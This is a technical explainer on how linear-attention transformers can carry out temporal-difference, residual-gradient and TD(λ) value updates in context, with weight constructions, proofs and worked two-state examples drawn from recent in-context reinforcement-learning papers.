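# How transformers can carry out temporal-difference and other reinforcement-learning updates in context

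## Background: value learning, linear attention and learning from the prompt

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. An agent normally stores what it learns in the parameters of a neural network, which a learning algorithm adjusts as experience comes in. But a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can take a record of states and rewards from an unfamiliar task and, with all its parameters fixed, return estimates of future reward or actions that improve as the record grows. Any learning then happens in the forward pass, the computation from input to output.

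For certain parameter settings, this computation is provably equivalent to a known reinforcement-learning update. In the simplest case, each layer performs one step of temporal-difference (TD) learning. The proofs are not long, but they draw on both value estimation and the algebra of attention, which textbooks usually treat separately.

### Value functions and the TD(0) update

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a with probability π(a|s), where π is its policy. It receives a reward and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. If the policy is fixed, averaging over the actions gives transition probabilities p(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) p(s′|s, a) and rewards r(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s, a). The result is a Markov reward process, which has states, random transitions and rewards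 but no actions.

A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | S₀ = s]

A state that always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 at each step has the value 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Separating the first reward from the later ones gives the Bellman equation, v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s) v(s′), in which the value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the states that can follow it.

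A table of values becomes impractical when there are many states, and the usual remedy is a linear estimate. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s) of d numbers, and its estimated value is the inner product w·φ(s), where w is a vector of d value weights. These weights are not the transformer's parameters. Learning the value function means finding a good w.

TD(0) does this one transition at a time. After a move from s to s′ with reward R, it computes

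δ = R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)

w ← w + α δ φ(s)

δ is the TD error. Its first two terms form the target, a new estimate of the value of s made from one observed reward and the current estimate for s′, and its last term is the old estimate. The step size α sets how far the weights move, and φ(s) sets the direction. Using the current estimate in the target is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo estimation instead uses the full sum of rewards that followed, so its target can't be computed until those rewards are in. A batch update computes δ for each of n recorded transitions with the same w, then adds the averaged update, (α/n) Σ δᵢ φ(sᵢ), to w once.

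TD(0) looks like gradient descent on the squared TD error, but it is not. The error depends on w in two places, and a true gradient step has to account for both:

Gradient descent on ½δ²: w ← w + α δ (φ(s) − γφ(s′))

TD(0): w ← w + α δ φ(s)

TD(0) is called a semi-gradient method because it differentiates the prediction but treats the bootstrapped target as a constant. Suppose two states each have their own feature, and so their own weight, and their value estimates are 2 and 4. The process moves from the first to the second with reward 1, and γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the TD error is 2.6. TD(0) raises the first estimate to 3.3 and leaves the second at 4. A full gradient step, which also differentiates the target, raises the first estimate to 3.3 too. But it lowers the second to 2.83, because lowering the target also shrinks the error, even though the transition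 gave no evidence that the second state is worth less.

The TD(0) update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) restates the reason, which is a lack of symmetry. Averaged over the states that the process visits in the long run, the TD(0) direction is b − Aw, where A is the average of φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ. If this direction were a gradient, A would have to be symmetric, because the order of partial derivatives doesn't matter. But the part of A that multiplies φ(s) by φ(s′) treats the earlier and later states differently, and in many processes it is not symmetric.

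TD(0) converges for linear value estimates if the features are linearly independent, the process keeps mixing through all its states, and the step sizes shrink suitably. Liu and Olshevsky explain this with what they call gradient splitting. They use a convex quadratic function whose minimum is the TD solution. The TD(0) direction has the same inner product with the line towards that minimum as half the function's negative gradient does, so the two may point in different directions but make equal progress towards the solution. The function is 1 − γ times the average squared distance between the current and final estimates, plus γ times a term for how unevenly that distance changes from one state to the next. This explanation does not extend to nonlinear estimates, for which TD can diverge.

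A proof that a transformer can carry out gradient descent in its forward pass does not automatically extend to TD. The TD target depends on w, so a transformer that carries out TD has to recompute the target at every step.

### Evaluation before improvement

Policy evaluation means estimating the value function of a fixed policy. Control is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Its basic step is policy improvement, which uses a policy's values to shift it towards actions that lead to better-valued outcomes. Alternating evaluation and improvement can reach an optimal policy, which is why Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call evaluation the foundation of control.

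Most experiments on learning from the prompt concern control, but Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) began their theory with evaluation in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* because, as textbooks note, understanding evaluation is often the first step towards understanding control. Evaluation is also simpler. With the policy fixed, there are no actions to choose and no exploration to arrange, the correct output is a single number, and each TD(0) step is linear in w. Improving the policy requires comparing actions, and every change of policy alters the data that the agent will see next. A proof that a network runs TD therefore shows only that it can predict reward, not that it can use those predictions to act better.

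### Attention as a matrix formula

A transformer works on a matrix Z whose columns are its input tokens. For policy evaluation this prompt matrix has one column per transition, holding the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state and the reward, and usually a last column for the query, the state whose value the network should estimate. Standard self-attention with a single head computes

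Attn(Z) = W_v Z softmax(Zᵀ W_kᵀ W_q Z)

where W_v, W_k and W_q are the value, key and query matrices, all of them fixed after training. The product inside the brackets is a table of scores, one for every pair of columns, and each score is an inner product between a transformed version of one column and a transformed version of the other. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each output column is then a weighted mixture of the transformed input columns.

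Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, P takes the place of W_v and Q the place of the product W_kᵀW_q:

LinAttn(Z) = P Z M (Zᵀ Q Z)

The mask M is an identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero. It keeps the query column out of the mixture, so that the query can draw on the recorded transitions but they cannot draw on the query. A residual connection adds the result to the layer's input instead of replacing it, and layer l of the network becomes

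Zₗ₊₁ = Zₗ + (1/n) Pₗ Zₗ M (Zₗᵀ Qₗ Zₗ)

Written column by column, the layer maps zⱼ to zⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢᵀ Q zⱼ) P zᵢ, where the sum runs over the n transitions. The name "linear attention" is a little misleading, since only the treatment of the scores is linear. The layer as a whole is a cubic function of its input because Z enters the formula three times.

The column formula also suggests why attention suits TD. A batch TD(0) update changes the estimate for a query state q by (α/n) Σ δᵢ φ(sᵢ)·φ(q). Like the column formula, this is a sum over recorded transitions in which an inner product with the query scales a number for each transition. A proof must therefore supply a P and a Q that make the numbers in the attention formula equal the TD errors at every layer, not just the first.

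### What a weight construction proves

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) set the precedent with ordinary regression. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, they showed that one linear attention layer, given pairs of inputs and targets in its prompt, can change its prediction for a new input exactly as one step of gradient descent on the squared error would. When they trained a single such layer on randomly generated linear regression tasks, it performed identically to one gradient step. They expected this result to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from their prompts.

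A result of this type is a weight construction, an explicit setting of a network's parameters together with a proof of what the forward pass then computes. It is much stronger than the familiar theorem that a wide enough neural network can approximate any function. Wang and colleagues point out that this theorem concerns only inputs and outputs, and leaves open how the network gets from one to the other and what its depth contributes. A weight construction also specifies the intermediate steps. If each layer performs one update, a ten-layer network performs ten, and one can check the state of the computation after each.

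However, the construction proves only that suitable parameters exist, not that any optimiser would find them. Wang and colleagues make this complaint about an earlier construction by Lin and colleagues for other reinforcement-learning algorithms, which they consider overly complicated and see no evidence that any pretraining would produce. The same linear transformer that can run TD(0) can also, with different parameters, run true gradient descent on the TD error, so we cannot tell from the architecture alone which of the two a trained network uses. Even for a single algorithm, the parameters are not unique. Von Oswald and colleagues note that scaling one product of matrices up and the other down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so anyone comparing trained parameters with constructed ones has to correct for this first.

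Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, separate two questions: how the learned parameters make learning in the forward pass possible, and why standard training would produce those parameters. A construction answers the first for any network whose parameters match it. Answering the second requires experiments on trained networks or an analysis of training. Deployed language models generally use more than linear attention, so a theorem about linear attention does not automatically apply to them.

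### Learning in context, and two ways to train for it

An ordinary policy network picks its action from the current state. In the setting that Moeini and colleagues survey, the network also receives a context. In the simplest case, this is the history of the agent's observations, actions and rewards in the current task, possibly over several episodes. In-context reinforcement learning means that the network gets better at a new task as this history accumulates in the prompt, while its parameters stay frozen. In policy evaluation, the network outputs a value estimate, and getting better means reducing its error. For example, Wang and colleagues averaged the error of a 15-layer linear transformer over 300 randomly generated tasks with different rewards, transitions and policies. The error fell as the context grew, although the parameters were the same for every task.

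Parameters shared across all those tasks cannot simply contain the right value function for each, so the network must be getting something from the prompt. Some of the literature uses "in-context reinforcement learning" to mean that the network runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm internally, and not for the visible improvement in its performance. I think a falling error curve is not enough to show that it runs such an algorithm, because every sensible estimator does better with more data. For control, there is also another possible explanation. Moeini and colleagues report the hypothesis that early agents of this kind performed task identification, in which the network works out which of its training tasks the present one resembles and then behaves as it would have in that task. Such an agent also improves as its history grows, until it has identified the task. It would be expected to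 fail on a task unlike any in training, and those early agents did show only limited generalisation to such tasks.

How much we can infer from the improvement also depends on how the network was pretrained. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to imitate the actions or updates of a given algorithm or expert. The standard example is algorithm distillation, introduced by Laskin and colleagues (2022), who recorded the full learning histories of a reinforcement-learning algorithm and trained a transformer to predict the next action. In reinforcement pretraining, the network learns only to act well or to predict values well, with no algorithm to imitate. An early example is RL², in which Duan and colleagues (2016) used an off-the-shelf policy-optimisation method to train a recurrent network, which reads its history step by step and carries a memory forward.

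Wang, Chandra and Zhang find it unsurprising that a network behaves like a learning algorithm after supervised pretraining, because it was trained to imitate one. They find the same behaviour surprising after reinforcement pretraining, where the training signal never specifies a learning procedure. That seems right, and it is why most of the theoretical interest in TD has been in reinforcement pretraining.

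The name TD can be confusing here because it refers to two algorithms in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. During pretraining, an outer TD algorithm adjusts the transformer's parameters across many random tasks, using the TD error of the transformer's own outputs. The parameters are then frozen, and any TD that takes place is an inner one, in which successive layers refine an implicit vector of value weights w for the single task in the prompt. The outer algorithm does not require the inner one, since it favors accurate value predictions however the network calculates them.

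## The weight setting that performs TD(0), one step per layer

Wang and colleagues give weights that make an L-layer linear transformer perform L batch TD(0) updates on the transitions in its prompt and then return the value estimate for a query state. The weights are sparse, with one nonzero entry in P and two nonzero blocks in Q, and every layer can use the same P and Q.

### The prompt matrix and the parameters

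Number the transitions in the prompt from 1 to n. Transition i goes from state sᵢ to state sᵢ′ with reward Rᵢ, and φᵢ and φᵢ′ stand for the feature vectors of those two states, with d entries each. The prompt matrix Z₀ has 2d + 1 rows and n + 1 columns:

```
       transition 1   ...   transition n    query
Z₀ = [     φ₁         ...       φₙ          φ(q)  ]    d rows
     [     γφ₁′       ...       γφₙ′         0    ]    d rows
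     [     R₁         ...       Rₙ           0    ]    1 row
```

The query q can be any state. The transitions normally come from one trajectory, so that s₁′ is s₂ and so on. But the proof allows arbitrary entries in the transition columns, so the transitions could also be in a different order or come from several trajectories.

Each layer has these parameters, with blocks of d, d and 1 rows and columns in Q:

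```
P = [ 0   0 ]          Q = [ −Cᵀ   Cᵀ   0 ]
    [ 0   1 ]              [  0    0    0 ]
                           [  0    0    0 ]
```

P has a single 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros everywhere else. C can be any d × d matrix and can differ between layers. The mask M is the one described earlier, and the network's output is minus the bottom right entry of the final matrix.

By Theorem 1, the output after l layers is wₗ·φ(q), where w₀ = 0 and

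wₗ₊₁ = wₗ + (1/n) Cₗ Σᵢ δᵢ(wₗ) φᵢ

δᵢ(w) = Rᵢ + γ w·φᵢ′ − w·φᵢ

If Cₗ is the identity matrix times a number α, this is exactly batch TD(0) with step size α.

### Why each layer is one TD step

Wang and colleagues prove the theorem with block matrices, but the argument is shorter if we work one column at a time. A layer changes column zⱼ to zⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢᵀ Q zⱼ) P zᵢ. We write yᵢ for the bottom entry of column i.

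Multiplying a column by P leaves yᵢ in the bottom position and zeros elsewhere. Each layer can therefore change only the bottom row, so the features above it stay the same throughout the network.

Multiplying out the score between columns i and j gives

zᵢᵀ Q zⱼ = (Cφᵢ)·(γφⱼ′ − φⱼ)

so the bottom row changes by

yⱼ ← yⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (Cφᵢ)·(γφⱼ′ − φⱼ)

The factor γφⱼ′ − φⱼ does not depend on i, so it can come out of the sum:

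yⱼ ← yⱼ + Δw·(γφⱼ′ − φⱼ), where Δw = (1/n) C Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ

Every column uses the same Δw. Now suppose that the bottom row holds the TD errors for some weight vector w, so that yᵢ = δᵢ(w). Then Δw is the TD(0) update for those weights. The new bottom entry is

Rⱼ + w·(γφⱼ′ − φⱼ) + Δw·(γφⱼ′ − φⱼ) = δⱼ(w + Δw)

which is the TD error for the updated weights. If the bottom row holds the current TD errors before a layer, it holds the current TD errors after it too. And it does hold them at the start, because with w = 0 every TD error is just the reward, and the prompt has the rewards in its bottom row.

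The same rule applies to the query column. Its reward and next-state features are both zero, as if the process ended there with no reward. Its "TD error" is therefore 0 + 0 − w·φ(q), which is minus the value estimate, so the output's sign must be flipped. For regression, von Oswald and colleagues similarly started the query's target entry at minus the initial prediction and multiplied by −1 at the end.

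The network carries n TD errors from layer to layer, and the vector w is only implicit in them, with no entries of its own in the matrix. Varying the query recovers w, since a query whose features are all zero except for a 1 in position k returns the k-th weight. Leaving w implicit takes more computation, because an attention layer compares every column with every other, whereas an ordinary batch update needs only one TD error per transition.

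In the regression construction, von Oswald and colleagues likewise described a gradient step as a change to the data with the weights left alone. Each layer subtracts the latest weight change's contribution to the prediction from every target, leaving the remaining error. TD complicates a proof modelled on gradient descent because a change in w also moves the bootstrapped target. One additional block, Cᵀ in the top row of Q, handles this by adding γΔw·φⱼ′, the amount by which the target has moved, to each error.

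The zeros in the second row of blocks make the update a semi-gradient, because a transition contributes to Δw only through the features of its current state, φᵢ, and not through those of its successor.

### What the free matrix C does

C can differ between layers, so the step size α in C = αI can too. A deep network could therefore take large steps in its early layers and small ones later. The step size also depends on the scale of P, so Q alone does not determine it.

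For a general C the update is preconditioned batch TD(0), meaning that the matrix C multiplies the update direction before the step. This can, for example, speed up learning along features that would otherwise change slowly. If C is invertible, the updates stop only when Σ δᵢφᵢ = 0, so the choice of C affects whether and how fast they converge to the TD solution, but not the solution itself.

A natural preconditioner corrects for how often each state occurs. With one-hot features, where each state has its own weight, a state that accounts for 1% of the transitions receives only 1% of the averaged update, and its estimate moves slowly. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of batch TD(0) that divides each state's update by its share of the visits. Starting from zero, the estimates after l updates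 are

r̂ + γP̂r̂ + … + (γP̂)ˡ⁻¹r̂

where P̂ contains the transition frequencies in the data and r̂ the average reward in each state. This is the expected discounted sum of the next l rewards in a process with those frequencies. Here each layer extends the horizon by exactly one reward.

However, a fixed C cannot supply this correction for every prompt, because C is part of the frozen parameters and the visit shares vary between trajectories. Zhao and colleagues compute the shares from the prompt before the TD layers begin, using additional attention heads and an operation that takes reciprocals. A fixed C can still account for structure common to all the tasks, such as a feature that is always on a much larger scale than the others.

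### Two states, worked through

Suppose states A and B have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the trajectory is A, reward 0, B, reward 1, A, and γ = 0.5. If the process keeps alternating, the true values satisfy v(A) = 0.5 v(B) and v(B) = 1 + 0.5 v(A), so v(A) = 2/3 and v(B) = 4/3.

There are two transitions, so n = 2 and the prompt matrix has five rows and three columns. With A as the query it is

```
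              A→B    B→A    query A
φ      (A)     1      0        1
       (B)     0      1        0
γφ′    (A)     0      0.5      0
       (B)     0.5    0        0
R              0      1        0
```

P and Q are both 5 × 5 matrices. P has a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros everywhere else. With C = I, only the first two rows of Q have nonzero entries:

```
Q, row 1:    −1    0    1    0    0
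Q, row 2:     0   −1    0    1    0
```

The scores ZᵀQZ depend only on the top four rows of the prompt matrix, which never change, so one table of scores serves for all layers:

```
                     to A→B    to B→A    to query A
from A→B              −1        0.5        −1
from B→A               0.5     −1           0
from query A          −1        0.5        −1       (masked)
```

Each layer multiplies every unmasked row of this table by the current bottom entry of the column that row comes from, sums the results, halves the sum because n = 2, and adds that to the bottom row. The bottom row starts as (0, 1, 0). In the first layer, the transition A→B contributes nothing because its entry is 0, and B→A contributes (0.5, −1, 0). Half of this is (0.25, −0.5, 0), so the new bottom row is (0.25, 0.5, 0).

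In the second layer both transitions contribute:

½ [0.25 × (−1, 0.5, −1) + 0.5 × (0.5, −1, 0)] = (0, −0.1875, −0.125)

The bottom row becomes (0.25, 0.3125, −0.125), and the estimate for A is 0.125. The estimate for B comes from replacing the query column with (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and running the network again. The transition columns go through the same values as before because the query never affects them.

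| After layer | TD error of A→B | TD error of B→A | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.219 | 0.25 | 0.906 |
| True value | | | 0.667 | 1.333 |

The first layer raises only the estimate for B, so the estimate for A stays at 0 even though the prompt contains a reward one transition after A. Raising B's estimate changes the TD error of A→B from 0 to 0.25, because the target for A includes half of B's new value. The second layer then moves A's estimate towards that target, so the reward at B first affects A's estimate at layer 2. With one-hot features, the same holds along longer chains, so a reward two transitions after a state cannot affect that state's estimate before layer 3, and each further transition adds another layer.

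If A and B shared a feature, the first layer would raise both estimates. This would be due to the shared feature, and would happen even if A never led to B.

After three layers, both estimates are still well below the true values. With these settings, each layer reduces the remaining error by roughly a quarter, and it takes about 16 layers to bring both within 0.01 of the true values.

### Why one layer cannot show bootstrapping

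Wang and colleagues add a corollary for single-layer networks. If the block Cᵀ is removed from Q, leaving −Cᵀ as the only nonzero block, the network still outputs one step of TD(0).

This looks odd at first, since Cᵀ is the block that keeps the bootstrapped targets up to date. But the block acts on the next-state features of the column that a layer is updating, and for the query column those are zero. It changes only the bottom entries of the transition columns, and in a one-layer network nothing reads those entries afterwards. (The last layer of a deeper network could drop the block for the same reason.)

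The first step itself is

w₁ = (1/n) C Σᵢ Rᵢ φᵢ

When w₀ = 0, the value estimates are all zero, so the target for each state in the first update is just its immediate reward. Neither γ nor any successor state appears in that update.

Now compare ordinary regression, with the state's features as the input and the immediate reward as the target. The least-squares loss is (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·φᵢ − Rᵢ)², and one gradient step with step size α gives

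w ← w + (α/n) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − w·φᵢ) φᵢ

Starting from w = 0, this gives w₁ again, with C = αI. A single step of TD(0) from zero weights is therefore the same computation as a single least-squares step on immediate rewards, the step that the regression construction of von Oswald and colleagues performs. No test of a one-layer network's outputs could distinguish the two, whatever the prompt.

The two choices of Q first give different estimates at the second layer. If we stack layers that use the corollary's Q, the bottom row holds the regression error, Rⱼ − w·φⱼ, and the network performs gradient descent on immediate rewards. In the two-state example, its estimates for A and B after the first three layers are (0, 0.5), (0, 0.75) and (0, 0.875), approaching (0, 1). The estimate for A stays at 0 because the immediate reward there is 0. The full Q gives (0.125, 0.75) at the second layer, where the 0.125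 is the first effect of bootstrapping.

With a different P, a single layer could compute TD errors for a fixed starting guess, a vector u. If the bottom row of P were (−u, u, 1), multiplying a transition column by it would give Rᵢ + γ u·φᵢ′ − u·φᵢ, which is the TD error for u. But u would be frozen with the other parameters, so it would be the same for every task. Bootstrapping from estimates formed from the prompt takes at least two layers, one to form the estimates and a later one to use them.

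Wang and colleagues found that their trained one-layer networks ended up with the corollary's Q, and their theoretical analysis of training covers only one-layer networks. Both results are formally about TD(0), but with one layer, TD(0) and regression on immediate rewards coincide. Evidence of bootstrapping must therefore come from networks with at least two layers.

### What the prompt already supplies

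One objection to the construction is that part of the TD computation is already done in preparing the prompt. Each column pairs a state's features with its successor's features, already multiplied by γ, and includes the matching reward. A real agent receives a sequence of states and rewards, and pairing each state with its successor is part of what distinguishes TD from regression.

The discounting is the less serious problem. If γ is the same for every task, the prompt can hold φᵢ′ unscaled and Q can have γCᵀ in place of Cᵀ, which gives the same scores. Putting γ in the prompt lets the same frozen parameters work for any discount factor. In either case the network must be given γ, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, because the discount factor can't be inferred from a trajectory of states and rewards.

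The pairing is more serious, because no choice of P and Q can replace it in this architecture. Each layer sums over the transition columns regardless of position, so shuffling them doesn't change the answer. This is harmless when every column holds a complete transition, but not when it holds only a state and its reward. In the two-state example, such columns would be (A, 0) and (B, 1). They fit a process that alternates between A and B, with values 2/3 and 4/3, but also one in which each state always leads back to itself, with values 0 and 2. A network that ignores position has to give the same answer for both.

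A network that starts from a raw sequence would therefore need positional information and a step that copies features between neighbouring columns, which ordinary attention can do. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) constructs a single attention head that uses position vectors to copy each input into the next token. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) notes that one softmax attention layer with two heads can compute the paired tokens that its theory assumes. So the preparation would add about one layer before the TD layers.

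There is also evidence that training can produce such a layer. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of gradient descent in the forward pass that assumed each token contained both the current and the previous observation. They then trained transformers with seven softmax attention layers to predict the next observation in raw sequences from simulated dynamical systems, with one observation per token. After training, a linear decoder could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. When each observation revealed the full state of the system, decoding worsened quickly for observations more than one step back, which fits a mechanism that joins only neighbouring observations. When observations revealed only part of the state, the first layer's output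 carried information from further back.

This makes the paired prompt a reasonable simplification, but the networks in that experiment predicted observations, not values, and had no rewards to align or discount factor to apply. The experiment shows that networks can learn to pair neighbouring tokens when prediction depends on it. Whether a network trained on values does the same would need a separate test.

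Another option is to build the pairing into the network. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a TD construction for softmax attention whose prompt holds only states and rewards, plus two blank rows. The first blank row stores the current value estimate for each column's state. A shift matrix with no trainable parameters moves each estimate back one column, to the preceding state, and the network multiplies it by γ and stores it in the second row. Each column then has a reward, a discounted estimate for the next state and an estimate for its own, which are all a TD error requires. This answers the complaint about the prompt, but it leaves open whether a network without the shift matrix would learn the pairing.

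Zhao and colleagues give their network input tokens that each already contain a state, its successor and the reward, so it also starts after the pairing step. They describe the network as working directly on raw transitions, and it does compute transition frequencies and apply the discount within the forward pass.

Their work shows that P and Q apply a general recurrence to whatever columns they receive, and that the columns' contents make the result TD. After compressing the prompt, their network runs the same P and Q as Wang and colleagues (with C = I) on columns that are no longer transitions. Each column instead represents a combination of states, chosen so that the network reproduces the first L rounds of their visit-corrected TD(0) exactly. In one test with 2,000 transitions, 24 states and 30 updates, 12 such columns were enough, and they took up 2.49 KiB of memory, compared with 383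 KiB for the original prompt format.

Even with pairing solved, the causal mask in a language-model-style transformer would be another obstacle. It lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, whereas the mask in Theorem 1 lets every transition draw on every other, including later ones. For regression on sequences, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues found that stacking one-step layers under a causal mask gives a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than ordinary gradient descent with the same number of steps.

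In the two-state example, a causal mask would let the column A→B draw only on itself. Its bottom entry starts at 0 and would stay there however many layers the network had, so the estimate for A would also be 0. A longer trajectory would help, because a second A→B transition, recorded after the reward at B, could draw on that reward. But the TD errors in different columns would then be computed with different weight vectors, each formed from a different part of the trajectory, so the layers would no longer perform the batch update in the theorem.

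## Residual gradient, TD(λ) and average-reward TD

In the TD(0) construction, P picks out each transition's TD error, Q sets the direction in which that error moves the value weights, and the mask M determines which transitions' errors and features are paired. Wang and colleagues change these parts to obtain three more policy-evaluation updates. They prove that a linear transformer can express all three, but leave open whether training would produce any of them. To check the algebra, they ran each construction and the update it should reproduce on the same random prompts. After 40 layers, the outputs still differed by only about 10⁻¹⁰.

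### Residual gradient fills two more blocks of Q

Residual gradient, from Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, is true gradient descent on the squared TD error, so its update follows φ − γφ′ where TD(0) follows φ. P and the mask stay the same, and Q becomes

```
Q = [ −Cᵀ    Cᵀ   0 ]
    [  Cᵀ   −Cᵀ   0 ]
    [  0     0    0 ]
```

The rows of Q act on the features of the transition that supplies the TD error, and its columns act on the features of the column that the layer is updating. The second row of blocks, which is zero for TD(0), therefore brings the successor's features into the update direction. The score between columns i and j is now

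zᵢᵀ Q zⱼ = C(φᵢ − γφᵢ′)·(γφⱼ′ − φⱼ)

The second factor is the same as for TD(0), so the earlier argument still applies and the bottom row holds the current TD errors at every layer. Only the change in the implicit weights is different:

Δw = (1/n) C Σᵢ δᵢ (φᵢ − γφᵢ′)

This is Corollary 2. When C = αI, the new Q is symmetric, unlike the TD(0) version. The same asymmetry prevents the TD(0) update from being a gradient.

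In the two-state example, only the transition B→A has a nonzero TD error at the start. Its error is 1 and its residual-gradient update direction is (0, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1), so the first layer estimates (−0.25, 0.5) for A and B, compared with (0, 0.5) under TD(0). Residual gradient lowers A's estimate because that estimate is part of the target for B. This moves it away from A's true value of 2/3.

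Residual gradient also reaches the true values here, but more slowly than TD(0). With C = I, it takes about 35 layers to get within 0.01 of them, compared with 16 for TD(0). It is still slower when each method uses its best constant step size. Each layer of TD(0) then cuts the error by 50%, while each layer of residual gradient cuts it by 20%.

The first step of residual gradient is (1/n) C Σᵢ Rᵢ(φᵢ − γφᵢ′), which involves γ and the successor states, unlike the first step of TD(0). The outputs of even a one-layer network can therefore distinguish the two methods.

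### Double sampling

The advantage of residual gradient is its stability. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson, 2019) points out that most semi-gradient algorithms can diverge when the value estimate is nonlinear or the data come from a different policy. Residual gradient converges to a local minimum in both cases under mild conditions, but it can converge to the wrong minimum when transitions are random.

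At the true values, the TD error from each state s averages to zero over the possible next states. The average squared TD error also includes a variance:

E[δ² | s] = (E[δ | s])² + Var(δ | s)

If the reward depends only on s, the variance is γ² Var(w·φ(s′)), which measures how much the discounted value estimates vary across the possible next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same term for a related problem in which the next state's value is a soft maximum over actions, and notes that the term does not vanish with more data. Because the term depends on w, minimising the squared TD error favours weights that give the possible next states similar values.

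Suppose state S leads to G or H with equal probability and no reward. The process then ends with a reward of 1 from G or 0 from H. With γ = 0.5, the true values of S, G and H are 0.25, 1 and 0. If the prompt uses one-hot features and contains both outcomes equally often, TD(0) converges to the true values, but residual gradient converges to 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1. Its estimate for G is 0.9 even though every visit to G gave a reward of 1, because moving the estimates for G and H closer together reduces the spread of the TD errors at S.

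An unbiased method would have to follow the gradient of ½(E[δ | s])², which involves a product of two averages, one of the TD error and one of the update direction. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that using a single transition for both gives the average of the product instead. Double sampling fixes this by taking the TD error from one next state and the direction from a second, drawn independently from the same starting state. However, an agent learning from experience sees only one next state at a time, as Zhu and Ying (2019) note in *Borrowing From the Future*. According to *Toward Efficient Gradient-Based Value Estimation* (2023), double sampling in a random environment is possible only with a correct model of the world. If each state has only one possible successor, the variance is zero and a second sample is unnecessary, which is why the two-state example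 showed no bias.

Wang and colleagues call their version of residual gradient naive because it does not address this problem. A prompt could in principle help, since it may contain several visits to the same state. In the example, the columns S→G and S→H are the two samples the method needs. But the construction multiplies each column's TD error by that column's own features. Combining different visits to one state would require a mask that depends on which states the trajectory visited, but M is fixed.

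### TD(λ) changes only the mask

In TD(0), each TD error changes the weights only along the features of the state where it occurred. TD(λ) also applies it to states visited earlier, using an eligibility trace, which is a decaying sum of the features of recent states. The textbook version is

e ← γλe + φ(s)

w ← w + αδe

With λ = 0 this is TD(0), and with λ = 1 it recovers Monte Carlo estimation.

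Corollary 3 keeps the P and Q of TD(0) and puts powers of λ below the diagonal of the mask. For three transitions and a query, the mask is

```
M = [ 1    0    0    0 ]
    [ λ    1    0    0 ]
    [ λ²   λ    1    0 ]
    [ 0    0    0    0 ]
```

To see where the trace comes from, we can write the layer for a general mask:

zⱼ ← zⱼ + (1/n) Σₖ Σᵢ Mₖᵢ (zᵢᵀ Q zⱼ) P zₖ

Here transition k supplies the TD error and transition i supplies the features. The original mask is zero unless k = i, so it combines each error only with its own features. The new mask also combines error k with the features of every earlier transition i, scaled by λᵏ⁻ⁱ. Collecting the features that go with each error gives

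Δw = (1/n) C Σₖ δₖ eₖ

eₖ = φₖ + λφₖ₋₁ + λ²φₖ₋₂ + … + λᵏ⁻¹φ₁

The second line is the same as eₖ = λeₖ₋₁ + φₖ with e₀ = 0, so the mask has produced a trace. (The published corollary numbers the states from 0 and also sets e₀ = 0, which would discard the first transition. The mask itself keeps it.)

However, this trace decays by a factor of λ at each step, whereas the textbook trace decays by γλ. The mask for the textbook version has (γλ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ in row k and column i, for i ≤ k. In the two-state example with λ = 1, the textbook mask gives estimates of 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B after one layer. These are proportional to the discounted value of the reward at B, which is 0.5 from A and 1 from B. The published mask gives 0.5 for both states because it doesn't discount the reward for the step from A to B.

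The link to Monte Carlo also depends on the γ. With the textbook mask and λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, and the total error applied to state i is

(Rᵢ + γRᵢ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻ⁱRₙ) + γⁿ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ w·φₙ′ − w·φᵢ

This is the observed discounted return minus the current estimate, with one bootstrapped value in place of everything after the end of the prompt. Under the published mask the intermediate estimates do not cancel, but the update is still reasonable. If the features can represent the true values, the TD errors at those values average to zero regardless of what came before, so neither trace moves the weights away from that solution on average. Reading the published λ as the product γλ also recovers the textbook algorithm, but the mask would then fit only one discount factor.

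With C = I and the textbook mask, the estimates for A and B in the two-state example are:

| After layer | TD(0) | Residual gradient | TD(λ), λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125, 0.75 | −0.094, 0.563 | 0.406, 0.813 |
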